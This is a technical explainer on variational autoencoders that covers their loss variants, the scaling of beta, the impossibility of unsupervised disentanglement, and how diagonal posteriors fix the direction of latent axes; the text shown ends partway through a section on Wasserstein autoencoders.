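# How loss functions, hyperparameters and random seeds affect what variational autoencoders appear to learn

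## Variational autoencoders, their loss variants and their settings

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks. One compresses each item in a dataset into a few numbers, and the other rebuilds the item from those numbers. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced the method in 2013, and researchers have since applied it to photographs, text, measurements of single cells and the spectra of stars and galaxies. Training needs no labels, yet the compressed numbers often correspond to properties a person would recognise. For example, one number may rise as an object moves to the right, or take different values for different types of galaxy. Such a match does not necessarily mean that the model has discovered a real property of the data.

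That conclusion is safe only if it still holds when someone retrains the model with different choices. The name "VAE" covers a family of loss functions with different penalties. Most of them have an adjustable weight, and the same nominal weight can have very different effects in two implementations.

### Encoder, decoder and objective

The encoder takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x) for each latent dimension (each coordinate of the compressed code). These define a normal distribution over codes, q(z|x), which is the posterior for that input. The centre of the posterior is the mean code, and a random draw from the posterior is a sampled code. The software computes the draw as z = μ(x) + s(x)·ε, where ε is standard normal noise, so that gradients can pass through the draw to the encoder. The decoder takes the sampled code and returns a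 distribution over data, p(x|z), whose centre serves as the reconstruction. The prior p(z) is a fixed distribution over codes, nearly always the standard normal, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension and no correlations between dimensions.

A single point per input is enough for compression, but a variational autoencoder spreads each input over a distribution. Portillo, Parejko and colleagues (2020) explain the reason in *Dimensionality Reduction of SDSS Spectra with Variational Autoencoders*, where they compressed galaxy spectra of 1,000 wavelength values into six latent numbers. An ordinary autoencoder can place its inputs at disjoint points with nothing meaningful in between, while overlapping distributions make it possible to interpolate between similar inputs.

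Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), averaged over the dataset:

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here E averages over sampled codes for the input x, and the first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs x from them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-ratio of two densities, which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The ELBO is called the "evidence lower bound" because it never exceeds log p(x), the log-probability (or "evidence") that the model assigns to the input. The gap between them is the KL divergence of the encoder's posterior from the exact posterior implied by the decoder and the prior.

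For normal distributions, the KL term has a closed form, the sum of ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²) over the latent dimensions. A dimension with μ = 0 and s = 1 for every input adds nothing to this sum and carries no information about the input, a state called posterior collapse.

The two terms of the ELBO conflict. Reconstruction is easiest when different inputs have narrow posteriors that lie far apart, because each code then corresponds to only one input. The KL term is smallest when every input has the same posterior, equal to the prior. The loss variants differ mostly in how they resolve this conflict.

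### What a disentangled code would look like

*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) introduced a dataset of simple images that later papers call dSprites. It contains 737,280 black-and-white images of 64×64 pixels, each showing one shape on an empty background. The images differ only in five factors of variation, the properties that the makers varied to generate the data: shape (square, oval or heart), size (6 values), rotation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). Every combination occurs once.

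In a disentangled code, each latent dimension responds to only one factor of variation. For dSprites, one dimension would change only when the shape moves horizontally, another only when it moves vertically, another only when its size changes, and so on. Researchers usually check this with a latent traversal, in which they encode an image, vary one latent dimension in steps (from −3 to 3, for example) while holding the others fixed, and decode at each step. If a heart in the image moves sideways without turning or changing size, the dimension appears to encode horizontal position.

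Higgins and colleagues examined a model with ten latent dimensions and a weight of 4 on the KL term. Five dimensions visibly tracked factors in the data. One tracked horizontal position, one vertical position and one size, while two shared rotation, roughly as a sine and a cosine. They listed no dimension for shape alone. In the ordinary VAE with the same networks, every dimension but one mixed at least two factors. They noted that nothing guarantees that dimensions will align with factors people find intuitive, though in their experience this was very common.

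Traversals are weak evidence for comparing methods because people have to judge them by eye. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, point out that a reliable comparison would need traversals from many reference images, random seeds and points in training, and would still be subjective. Most scientific data have no known factors, and for such data, they add, there was no other viable option.

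People want disentangled codes for several reasons. Higgins and colleagues give the example of a small green apple. If its shape, colour and size are in separate dimensions, a classifier that relies on shape keeps working on large red apples. They also hoped that disentangled codes would help models learn new tasks faster and handle unseen combinations sensibly. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) lists further hopes from the literature, including removing nuisance factors and answering counterfactual questions. Scientists have a more direct reason to want these codes, because a dimension that responds to only one thing is a candidate for a measurable quantity.

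Statistical independence between latent dimensions is a weaker property than disentanglement, and Higgins and colleagues distinguished the two. Principal component analysis, for instance, yields uncorrelated components that generally do not each match a single factor. Most of the loss variants nevertheless work by encouraging independence.

### Splitting the KL term

The KL term in the ELBO concerns one input at a time. Its average over the dataset splits into two parts. The split uses the aggregate posterior q(z), which is the distribution of sampled codes over the whole dataset, or in other words the average of all the individual posteriors. Add and subtract log q(z) inside the average:

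E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))]
= E[log q(z|x) − log p(z)]
= E[log q(z|x) − log q(z)] + E[log q(z) − log p(z)]
= I(x;z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

I(x;z) is the mutual information between input and code, or how much a sampled code reveals about which input it came from. It has an upper limit for any finite dataset. For dSprites, which has 737,280 images, the limit is the information needed to identify one image, ln 737,280 ≈ 13.5 nats (a nat is the unit of information with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The other part, KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), compares the overall distribution of codes with the prior and does not depend on which input produced which code.

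Kim and Mnih explain that penalising I(x;z) removes information from the code, which makes reconstructions worse, while penalising the second part pulls the overall distribution of codes towards the prior. Because the prior's dimensions are independent, this second penalty favours independent latent dimensions.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, took the second part further apart. For a prior with independent dimensions,

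KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) = KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

where zⱼ is the j-th latent dimension. The first piece is the total correlation. It measures how far the latent dimensions are from being independent of one another, and it is zero only when they are. To give a sense of scale, two normally distributed dimensions with a correlation of 0.9 have a total correlation of −½ ln(1 − 0.81), or about 0.83 nats. The second piece, the dimension-wise KL, compares each latent dimension by itself with its own prior. So the average KL term has three components: mutual information, total correlation and dimension-wise KL. An ordinary VAE gives all of them a weight of 1.

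### β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE

β-VAE, the proposal of Higgins and colleagues, multiplies the whole KL term by a regularisation weight β:

E[log p(x|z)] − β·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The β-VAE objective comes from the constrained problem of reconstructing the input as well as possible while keeping the KL term below a limit, and β is the Lagrange multiplier for that limit. Setting β = 1 gives the ordinary VAE. Setting β > 1 penalizes all three components of the KL term more heavily, so the latent variables become more independent but carry less information about the input. Kim and Mnih attribute the blurry reconstructions of β-VAE to this loss of information.

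There are two readings of why β-VAE disentangles at all, and they led to different successors. In one, the loss of information is what does the job. Burgess and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, describe β as a restriction on the capacity of the latent bottleneck. When capacity is scarce, the argument goes, the network spends it first on whichever factor reduces the reconstruction error most. Their AnnealedVAE therefore widens the bottleneck gradually:

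E[log p(x|z)] − γ·|KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − C|

The target C starts at zero and rises during training to a value large enough for good reconstructions. A high γ holds the KL term close to C, so the penalty controls the size of the KL term but not how it is divided among the three components.

The other reading credits the total correlation. Kim and Mnih argue that penalising mutual information more than a VAE does may be neither necessary nor desirable, and their FactorVAE adds a penalty for dependence alone:

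ELBO − γ·KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ))

Computing the total correlation exactly is impractical because q(z) is a mixture with one component per training example. FactorVAE instead estimates it with a second network, a discriminator. For each batch of sampled codes, FactorVAE also makes a scrambled batch by shuffling each latent dimension separately across the examples, which removes any dependence between dimensions. The discriminator learns to distinguish real codes from scrambled ones, and its output gives an estimate of the density ratio in the total correlation.

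Chen and colleagues arrived at the same objective independently. In their β-TCVAE each component has its own weight, and in the version they recommend only the total correlation has a weight other than 1:

E[log p(x|z)] − I(x;z) − β·KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) − Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

A FactorVAE with weight γ and a β-TCVAE with β = 1 + γ thus have mathematically the same objective, but they estimate total correlation differently. FactorVAE trains a second network, a discriminator, while β-TCVAE uses a biased formula based on the current batch. The estimators are not interchangeable in practice, and Locatello and colleagues note that the discriminator's estimate is consistently below the true total correlation. On the dispute over mutual information, Chen and colleagues removed the penalty on it entirely and saw no significant difference in performance, which fits the second reading better than the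 first.

A low total correlation does not prove that the code is good. Kim and Mnih describe an extreme case in which every posterior equals the prior, so the total correlation is zero but the code carries no information about the input. They conclude that any comparison has to control for reconstruction error.

DIP-VAE replaces the total correlation with something simpler to compute. Kumar and colleagues, who proposed it in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017), match the covariance matrix of the codes to that of the prior, which is the identity matrix. There are two versions:

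DIP-VAE-I: ELBO − λₒ·Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov[μ(x)]ᵢⱼ² − λ_d·Σᵢ (Cov[μ(x)]ᵢᵢ − 1)²

DIP-VAE-II: the same, with the covariance of sampled codes, Cov[z], in place of Cov[μ(x)]

The two versions treat spare dimensions differently. By the law of total covariance, Cov[z] equals Cov[μ(x)] plus the average posterior covariance. The encoder's posteriors have no correlations, so the added matrix is diagonal and the two versions differ only in how they treat the diagonal entries. DIP-VAE-I penalizes any mean code whose variance across the dataset differs from 1, so every latent dimension has to carry information to satisfy the penalty. In DIP-VAE-II, a collapsed dimension already satisfies the penalty because its posterior variance is 1. Kumar and colleagues therefore prefer version II when the code has more dimensions than the data have factors. With version I, a single factor may be spread over several dimensions.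 Neither version penalizes dependence that doesn't show up in the covariance.

### InfoVAE and the Wasserstein autoencoder

*InfoVAE* (Zhao, Song and Ermon, 2017) was motivated by two problems with the ELBO. First, a model can have a good ELBO but a poor approximate posterior. The paper proves this for a dataset of two values, −1 and 1. If the decoder's noise can be arbitrarily small, the ELBO grows without limit as the encoder maps the two inputs to ever narrower posteriors ever further from zero, while the distance to the exact posterior also becomes infinite. High-dimensional data make the problem worse. A shift of ε in each of n dimensions produces a KL divergence of nε²/2, so errors in an image with thousands of pixels outweigh errors in a code with ten dimensions. Second, with a very flexible decoder, the ELBO can reach its optimum while the code carries no information.

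InfoVAE has one weight for each complaint: λ for the match between aggregate posterior and prior, and α for a reward on mutual information. In the form that one can train, the objective is

E[log p(x|z)] − (1 − α)·KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) − (α + λ − 1)·D(q(z), p(z))

averaged over the data, where D is a divergence between the aggregate posterior and the prior. If D is the KL divergence, the split of the KL term shows what the weights do. The middle term contributes (1 − α)·I(x;z) and (1 − α)·KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)). Adding the last term leaves

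E[log p(x|z)] − (1 − α)·I(x;z) − λ·KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

so 1 − α is the price of information and λ the price of a mismatch with the prior. Some older models are special cases:

- α = 0 and λ = 1 give the ordinary VAE, since both prices are 1.
- λ = β and α = 1 − β give β-VAE, with both prices equal to β.
- α = 1 removes the charge for information. Only the aggregate term remains, with weight λ.

In the VAE and β-VAE cases the coefficient α + λ − 1 is zero, so the reductions hold for any D. Zhao and colleagues consider β-VAE limited because a large λ requires a strongly negative α, which heavily penalizes mutual information. *Stellar parameter prediction and spectral simulation using machine learning* (2024) repeats these reductions but renames the weights λ_MI and λ_MMD, so comparing values across fields requires checking the notation first.

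In practice D is usually the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that one can estimate from samples. It needs a kernel k, a function that is large when two codes are close and small when they are far apart. The squared MMD is

E[k(z,z′)] for pairs from the prior + E[k(z,z′)] for pairs from the aggregate posterior − 2·E[k(z,z′)] for mixed pairs

and for suitable kernels it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With MMD in place of KL the tidy two-price form no longer holds exactly. A model with α = 0 and λ = 1,000, one of the settings that Zhao and colleagues used, is an ordinary VAE with an MMD penalty of weight 999 on top.

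They also ran experiments with α = 1, and they recommend α = 0 for simple decoders and α = 1 for complex ones. The name "InfoVAE" is therefore ambiguous unless α is stated. Portillo and colleagues keep α as a free parameter in their loss, while Ezukwoke, Hoayek and colleagues (2022), in *GCVAE*, treat the α = 1 case as the standard InfoVAE. The loss used by Portillo and colleagues may therefore penalize mutual information between the input and the latent code, which the α = 1 loss does not.

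The Wasserstein autoencoder (WAE) of Tolstikhin, Bousquet and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Auto-Encoders*, comes from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the least cost. They show that for a decoder G without noise the transport cost between the data and the model's output equals the smallest average reconstruction cost c(x, G(z)) among all encoders whose aggregate posterior matches the prior exactly. An exact match is hard to enforce, so they relax it to a penalty and minimise

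E[c(x, G(z))] + λ·D(q(z), p(z))

with D either the MMD (WAE-MMD) or a discriminator's estimate (WAE-GAN). In their own description, WAEs "simply drop the mutual information term" from the VAE's penalty. Since no term charges for information, the encoder can be deterministic, with a single point for each input, and in all their experiments it was.

InfoVAE with α = 1 is closely related to a WAE with a random encoder. If the WAE's cost is squared error and InfoVAE's decoder is normal with fixed variance σ², the two objectives are the same up to a constant factor when the WAE's λ equals 2σ² times InfoVAE's λ. The resemblance is looser when the WAE's encoder is deterministic. However, InfoVAE with α = 1 also has little to prevent its posteriors from shrinking to points, and Zhao and colleagues note that one has to keep the posterior variance from vanishing.

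Setting the variants side by side shows how little some of them differ and how much others do.

| Loss variant | Weight on I(x;z) | Weight on total correlation | Weight on dimension-wise KL | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| β-VAE | β | β | β | |
| AnnealedVAE | shared | shared | shared | γ weights the distance of the sum from a rising target C |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 | a discriminator estimates the total correlation |
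| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 | a batch formula estimates the total correlation |
| DIP-VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | extra penalty on the covariance of mean or sampled codes |
| InfoVAE | 1 − α | λ | λ | exact for KL; MMD usually replaces the extra aggregate term |
| WAE | 0 | λ, jointly with the next column | λ | MMD or a discriminator replaces KL throughout |

### Settings and benchmark data

A configuration is a loss variant together with all its settings, and a run is one configuration trained with one random seed. Papers report the regularisation weight most reliably, but several other settings also matter.

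One setting is the number of latent dimensions. Higgins and colleagues used 10 for dSprites and 32 for photographs of faces. In a WAE with a deterministic encoder, too many dimensions can make the objective unattainable. Tolstikhin and colleagues warn that if the latent space has more dimensions than the data intrinsically need, the codes lie on a lower-dimensional surface within it and cannot fill out a normal distribution. They chose 8 dimensions for handwritten digits and 64 for faces.

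Models with an MMD penalty also depend on the kernel. Tolstikhin and colleagues first tried the common Gaussian kernel, but it failed to pull outliers back towards the prior, because the kernel and its gradient are practically zero for codes that far away. They switched to the inverse multiquadratic kernel, C/(C + ‖z − z′‖²), which falls off more slowly. Kernel width and latent size also change the scale of the MMD. *Closed-form Expressions for Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Applications to Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* (Rustamov, 2019) gives a formula for how much the squared MMD varies between batches when the codes already match the prior. For batches of 100 and the kernel exp(−‖z − z′‖²/4), the standard deviation is about 10⁻³ with 8 latent dimensions and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 64, so a λ of 10 is not the same penalty in both cases. Rustamov proposes dividing the MMD by this standard deviation,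 which makes values of λ more comparable.

Other settings include the decoder's noise model, the network architecture, the optimiser and the batch size. The random seed fixes the initial network weights, the order of the training examples and the noise in the sampled codes. Early papers already had to deal with its effects. For their headline scores, Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model with different seeds, scored each copy three times and discarded the lower half of the thirty scores to exclude runs that had diverged.

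Locatello and colleagues later separated these influences by design. They gave every method the same convolutional architecture, optimiser, batch size, noise model (Bernoulli) and latent size (10), and varied only the method, the weight and the seed. Six methods, six weights and 50 seeds make 1,800 runs per dataset, and with eight datasets more than 14,000 in total. Those datasets have become the standard test material, because the factors of variation behind every image are known:

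- dSprites: the white shapes on black described above.
- Color-dSprites: the same shapes, each in a random colour.
- Noisy-dSprites: white shapes on a background of random noise.
- Scream-dSprites: the shapes on random patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*, in random tints.
- Cars3D: renderings of car models from different angles.
- SmallNORB: photographs of toys under different lighting and camera angles.
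- Shapes3D: a coloured solid in a simple coloured room.
- MPI3D: photographs of a robotic arm that holds an object.

Researchers also repeatedly use two datasets whose factors are not all known, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CelebA (celebrity faces).

### The units of β

Suppose the decoder returns a normal distribution around the reconstruction x̂, with the same fixed variance σ² for every pixel. Up to a constant, −log p(x|z) is then ‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²), where ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared error summed over all pixels. A β-VAE minimises

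‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²) + β·KL

Multiply this by 2σ², which does not move the minimum:

‖x − x̂‖² + 2βσ²·KL

The trade-off depends only on the product βσ². A model with β = 1 and σ² = 1 makes the same trade-off as one with β = 100 and σ² = 0.01, although the first would usually be called a plain VAE and the second a heavily regularised β-VAE. Readers can therefore learn very little from β without knowing σ². The same parameters minimise both losses, but training can still differ if the step size isn't adjusted for the rescaling. The equivalence holds only when σ² is fixed, because if training also adjusts σ², the "constant" includes a ln σ² term that has to stay in the loss.

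The scale of the data also affects the balance between the reconstruction and KL terms. Pixel values from 0 to 255 produce squared errors 255² = 65,025 times as large as values from 0 to 1, so if σ² and β are unchanged, the KL term's weight relative to the reconstruction term is 65,025 times smaller. Models with a Bernoulli decoder, which outputs each pixel's probability of being white, have no σ² to set, and their β is not on the same scale as the β of a Gaussian model.

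Much larger discrepancies come from an innocent line of code. Deep-learning libraries often average the squared error over all values by default, while programmers usually sum the KL term over latent dimensions. For a colour image of 64×64 pixels with three channels there are 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values, and the loss in such a program is

‖x − x̂‖²/12,288 + 1·KL

The program is running a β-VAE with β = 6,144, although its KL weight of 1 suggests a plain VAE. Multiplying the loss by 12,288/2 converts it to the unit-variance convention (σ² = 1), so the error term becomes ½‖x − x̂‖² and the KL weight becomes 6,144. Equivalently, the program is running a plain VAE whose decoder assumes noise with a standard deviation of √6,144 ≈ 78, on pixels that range only from 0 to 1. For β to be 1, the weight in the code would have to be 1/6,144, about 0.00016. If the code also averages the KL term over,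 say, ten latent dimensions, the program's β drops to about 614.

Higgins and colleagues had a partial answer to this problem. They defined a normalised weight

β_norm = βM/N

where M is the number of latent dimensions and N the number of input values. It is the weight that appears when one averages the log-likelihood over pixels and the KL term over latent dimensions. The conversion changes the picture of their own experiments. They used β = 4 for dSprites and β = 5 for images of chairs, which sounds almost the same. With 10 and 32 latent dimensions and 4,096 pixels in both cases, the normalised values are 0.0098 and 0.039, a factor of four apart. For CelebA they used β = 250 with 32 latent dimensions and 12,288 values, which comes to 0.65. The program in the example above, with ten latent dimensions and a summed KL term, would have a β_norm of 5.

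Even the normalised weight, β_norm, does not carry over from one model to another. When Higgins and colleagues varied the latent size on dSprites, larger codes needed a larger β_norm for the best disentanglement. The formula also leaves out the decoder's noise. Their CelebA model had a Gaussian decoder, while the dSprites and chairs models had Bernoulli decoders, so the CelebA value of 0.65 is not on the same scale as the other two.

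## What fixes the direction of the latent axes

When we say that the third latent dimension encodes size, we assume that training favored aligning the third axis with size. If rotating the latent space never changes the loss, training did not favor that alignment, and another random seed may spread size over several dimensions. Most of the penalties described so far are unchanged by rotation.

### The impossibility theorem

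Suppose that two factors, horizontal position z₁ and size z₂, generate a set of images. They are independent, both have a standard normal distribution, and a decoder G turns each pair into an image. Now rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2
ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Each new coordinate has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the new pair has the same distribution as the old one. A second decoder that undoes the rotation and then applies G produces the same images with the same probabilities. But increasing ẑ₁ by 1 raises both z₁ and z₂ by about 0.71, so the object moves to the right and grows at the same time.

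No number of images is enough to distinguish the two models. Both sets of codes have a total correlation of zero and the identity as covariance matrix, so the dependence penalties in FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE do not favor the first model.

Locatello and colleagues proved a general result for priors with at least two dimensions whose density is a product of one-dimensional densities. For any such prior, there are infinitely many invertible maps f of the latent space onto itself that preserve the distribution of codes, while almost everywhere each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. A code that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z is therefore completely entangled with respect to f(z), and a method that uses only images cannot determine which of the two generated them.

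Normal distributions make the example simple, but the theorem does not require them. One can stretch two independent uniform factors separately until each is normal, rotate the pair, and then undo the stretching. This produces two independent uniform variables, each of which mixes both original factors.

The problem was already known from independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering independent signals from mixtures of them. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that the signals cannot in general be recovered when the mixing is nonlinear. Locatello and colleagues cite this result and say that the main novelty of their own work is that it explicitly constructs completely entangled alternatives.

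The theorem shows that no unsupervised method can guarantee disentangled codes for every possible process behind the data, even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. As Locatello and colleagues say, this does not mean that such methods must fail on a given dataset. Real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) can exploit. The bias must single out one solution, and that solution must match the process behind the data.

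### The linear VAE and principal components

VAEs disentangle simple datasets to some degree, so they must be biased toward certain directions for the latent axes. This bias comes from the encoder's posterior, whose covariance matrix is diagonal, meaning that the latent dimensions are uncorrelated. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, show that rotating the encoder and decoder together changes neither the likelihood nor the ELBO, as long as the prior is the same in every direction. This requires an encoder that can express the rotated posterior. A diagonal posterior with unequal variances acquires correlations when it rotates, and a standard VAE encoder cannot represent them. The "accident" in the title is that people presumably chose diagonal posteriors for convenience.

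The linear VAE shows the effect exactly. Its decoder computes Wz + b with noise of variance σ², and its encoder is linear too. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, compare it with probabilistic principal component analysis, which has the same decoder but uses the exact posterior. Principal components are perpendicular directions in the data, in order of decreasing variance. The likelihood is highest for

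W = U(Λ − σ²I)^½ R

where the columns of U are the principal components, the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance of the data along each of them, and R is any rotation. The likelihood does not depend on R, but the exact posterior does, since its covariance is σ²RᵀΛ⁻¹R. If the variances in Λ all differ, this matrix is diagonal only when R merely reorders the axes or flips their signs. A linear VAE therefore reaches its best ELBO only when each latent dimension corresponds to one principal component.

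Take data with variances 4 and 1 along two principal components, and σ² = 0.1. Without rotation, the exact posterior has variances 0.1/4 = 0.025 and 0.1/1 = 0.1 and no correlation, and the encoder can match it perfectly. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both variances are 0.0625 and the correlation has a magnitude of 0.6. The best diagonal substitute has a variance of 0.04 in each dimension, and the ELBO falls short of the log-likelihood by −½ ln(1 − 0.6²), about 0.22 nats per data point. For variances λ₁ and λ₂ and a rotation by θ, the shortfall is

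½ ln(1 + sin²(2θ)·(λ₁ − λ₂)²/(4λ₁λ₂))

which is zero at multiples of 90 degrees and, in this example, already 0.03 nats at 10 degrees.

Several papers reached this result in different ways. *Hidden Talents of the Variational Autoencoder* (2017) contains the underlying inequality, which states that the loss with a diagonal posterior is never lower than with an unrestricted one, and that the two are equal only if WᵀW is diagonal. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) demonstrates numerically that the log-likelihood stays constant during a rotation, while the ELBO equals the log-likelihood only at multiples of 90 degrees. Lucas and colleagues add that training cannot get stuck in a local maximum at the wrong angle, because a small rotation that brings the columns of W closer to perpendicular always raises the ELBO.

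If both variances are 4 instead, the exact posterior covariance is 0.025 times the identity for any R, so the shortfall is zero at every angle and all rotations are optimal. The random seed therefore determines the direction of the axes.

Rolínek and colleagues tested this case with points spread evenly over a square embedded in three dimensions. Four restarts of a linear β-VAE gave four different rotations. The average disentanglement score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.28. Stretching one factor by 1.2 raised it to 0.76 ± 0.25, and stretching it by 1.5 raised it to 0.98 ± 0.06. They write that the degeneracy disappears even for small rescaling, but this seems overstated for a factor of 1.2, where scores varied almost as much as with no stretching. This may be because the model gains little from finding the right axes at 1.2. By the formula, the shortfall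 at the worst angle is only about 0.017 nats, compared with 0.08 at 1.5.

Even when the axes are fixed, they may not match the true factors. Suppose two independent factors a and b, each with variance 1, generate two nearly noise-free measurements, 2a + b and b. The factors change the measurements along the directions (2, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Principal components are perpendicular, so they cannot match both directions. The two latent dimensions come out as 0.85a + 0.53b and 0.85b − 0.53a. Every well-trained run would produce these same mixtures of the factors, up to order and sign. The representation is therefore statistically identifiable, meaning that retraining yields the same representation, but not structurally identifiable, which would require it to match the true factors.

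### Nonlinear decoders

A neural decoder is approximately linear around any given code, though no single matrix W describes it everywhere. Its Jacobian J is the matrix of first derivatives at that code, and column j shows how fast each pixel changes as zⱼ increases.

Rolínek and colleagues start from the noise in sampled codes. Noise of variance sⱼ² in dimension j adds about ‖cⱼ‖²sⱼ² to the squared reconstruction error, where cⱼ is column j of the Jacobian. The encoder can reduce this noise, but the KL term contains −½ ln sⱼ², which grows as the variance shrinks. If the sum of these logarithmic terms is fixed, the added error is smallest when all the products ‖cⱼ‖²sⱼ² are equal, so dimensions with a stronger effect on the image get more precision. This minimum error grows with the product of the column lengths.

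Rotating the latent space changes the lengths of these columns but not the volume of the box they span. Among boxes of equal volume, the product of the edge lengths is smallest when the edges are perpendicular. The loss therefore favours decoders in which different latent dimensions change the image in perpendicular directions.

Their worked example is a decoder that maps (x, y) to (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y). The squared column lengths are 50 and 3, and the remaining error is proportional to 2√(50·3) ≈ 24.5. Rotating the latent axes by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and more than doubles that figure, to 52.4. Because the original columns are not quite perpendicular, the best rotation would reduce it to 23.2.

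The proof assumes that each latent dimension is either precise, with a posterior variance far below 1, or collapsed, and that the decoder is roughly linear over the width of a posterior. Rolínek and colleagues also simplify the problem by optimising over a separate rotation at each data point. A real network has one set of weights for all data points, so it may be unable to make the columns of its decoder's Jacobian perpendicular everywhere.

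To test the explanation, they trained a β-VAE whose encoder returns a full covariance matrix, which restores the freedom to rotate the latent axes. They then measured how far the columns of each decoder's Jacobian were from perpendicular, where 0 means exactly perpendicular. On dSprites, the average distance was 0.76 for a β-VAE with β = 4 and 1.08 for an ordinary VAE. With the full covariance matrix, it was 1.73, close to the 1.86 of a decoder with random weights.

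### An exact identity, and why it holds only on average

Allen (2026), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, puts an exact relation in place of the approximations. For a decoder G with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the normal posterior that maximises the β-VAE objective has a covariance matrix Σ that satisfies

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/(βσ²))·E[JᵀJ − (x − G(z))ᵀH]

E averages over sampled codes for the input x, and H contains the decoder's second derivatives, so the last term is the reconstruction error weighted by the decoder's curvature. Σ⁻¹ is the posterior precision. Apart from the curvature term, the identity implies that the code is most precise in directions where the output changes fastest. In the linear example, H is zero, and with β = 1 the precisions are 1 + 3.9/0.1 = 40 and 1 + 0.9/0.1 = 10, the reciprocals of the posterior variances 0.025 and 0.1. Again, β and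 σ² matter only through their product.

An encoder with diagonal covariances can fully satisfy the identity only if the right-hand side is also diagonal. Otherwise it matches only the diagonal entries and the objective falls short, as it did above by 0.22 nats. Training can close this gap by changing the decoder.

Allen then asks what the decoder would have to look like for disentanglement, which he defines through the distribution of the decoder's noise-free outputs. This distribution must split into independent one-dimensional factors, each controlled by one latent dimension. He proves that this happens if and only if two conditions hold almost everywhere:

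- **C1:** the right singular vectors of the Jacobian are the latent axes, so its columns are perpendicular.
- **C2:** the strength with which a latent dimension changes the output (its singular value) does not depend on the other latent dimensions.

C2 is demanding. For example, moving a white square sideways on a black background brightens the pixels along one vertical edge and darkens those along the other. Growing the square brightens both edges, so their contributions to the inner product cancel and C1 holds for position and size. But C2 fails because the effect of position depends on size: a larger square has longer edges, so the squared strength of the sideways movement's effect is about 2*a* for a square with sides of *a* pixels. By Allen's definition, a decoder with one dimension for position and one for size would therefore not be perfectly disentangled, although most people would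 call it disentangled.

The training pressure towards C1 and C2 is also indirect. The identity constrains an average over the posterior, so Jacobian columns can satisfy it on average without being perpendicular at each point. It also constrains a difference between two terms, so off-diagonal entries in the Jacobian term can cancel against entries in the curvature term. C1 follows only if both terms are diagonal at each point, and C2 then follows to a first approximation. There is no pressure in regions where no posterior has appreciable mass. Allen suggests that these gaps may explain why disentanglement in VAEs is inconsistent in practice. This is plausible, but he does not show that the failed runs are the ones in which such cancellations occur.

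The identity also suggests why a larger β can help. Raising β widens the posteriors, so the pressure covers more of the latent space and applies to several inputs at once where their posteriors overlap. Allen trained VAEs with ten latent dimensions on dSprites and averaged over five runs. Disentanglement and the diagonality of the derivative terms both broadly rose with β when the posteriors were diagonal, but showed no clear trend when the posteriors had full covariance matrices. The Jacobian term became more diagonal than the curvature term, as expected if C1 is easier to obtain than C2.

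Allen also proves a form of structural identifiability. A VAE with diagonal posteriors recovers the factors up to order and sign if the true process and the trained decoder both satisfy C1 and C2 and their output distributions match. The exceptions are degenerate cases similar to the equal variances above. Researchers can check whether the trained decoder satisfies C1 and C2, but for most scientific data they can't check whether the true process does. This matters because a VAE may follow the strongest perpendicular directions in the data whether or not they are the factors. Researchers have since altered datasets so that these directions no longer align with the factors.

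### The Wasserstein autoencoder has no preferred axes

All of this depends on noise in the code. The Wasserstein autoencoders that Tolstikhin and colleagues trained have deterministic encoders, and their loss does not change at all under rotation. Let e(x) be the code for input x. For any rotation R, replace the encoder by Re(x) and the decoder by G(Rᵀz), and follow each term of the loss with an MMD penalty:

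- **Reconstructions:** the new reconstruction is G(RᵀRe(x)) = G(e(x)), the same as before.
- **Pairs of codes:** rotation preserves distances, so the average kernel value stays the same if the kernel depends only on distance.
- **Pairs from the prior:** these do not involve the encoder.
- **Mixed pairs:** the distance from z to Re(x) equals the distance from Rᵀz to e(x), and Rᵀz has the same distribution as z because the standard normal prior is isotropic (the same in every direction).

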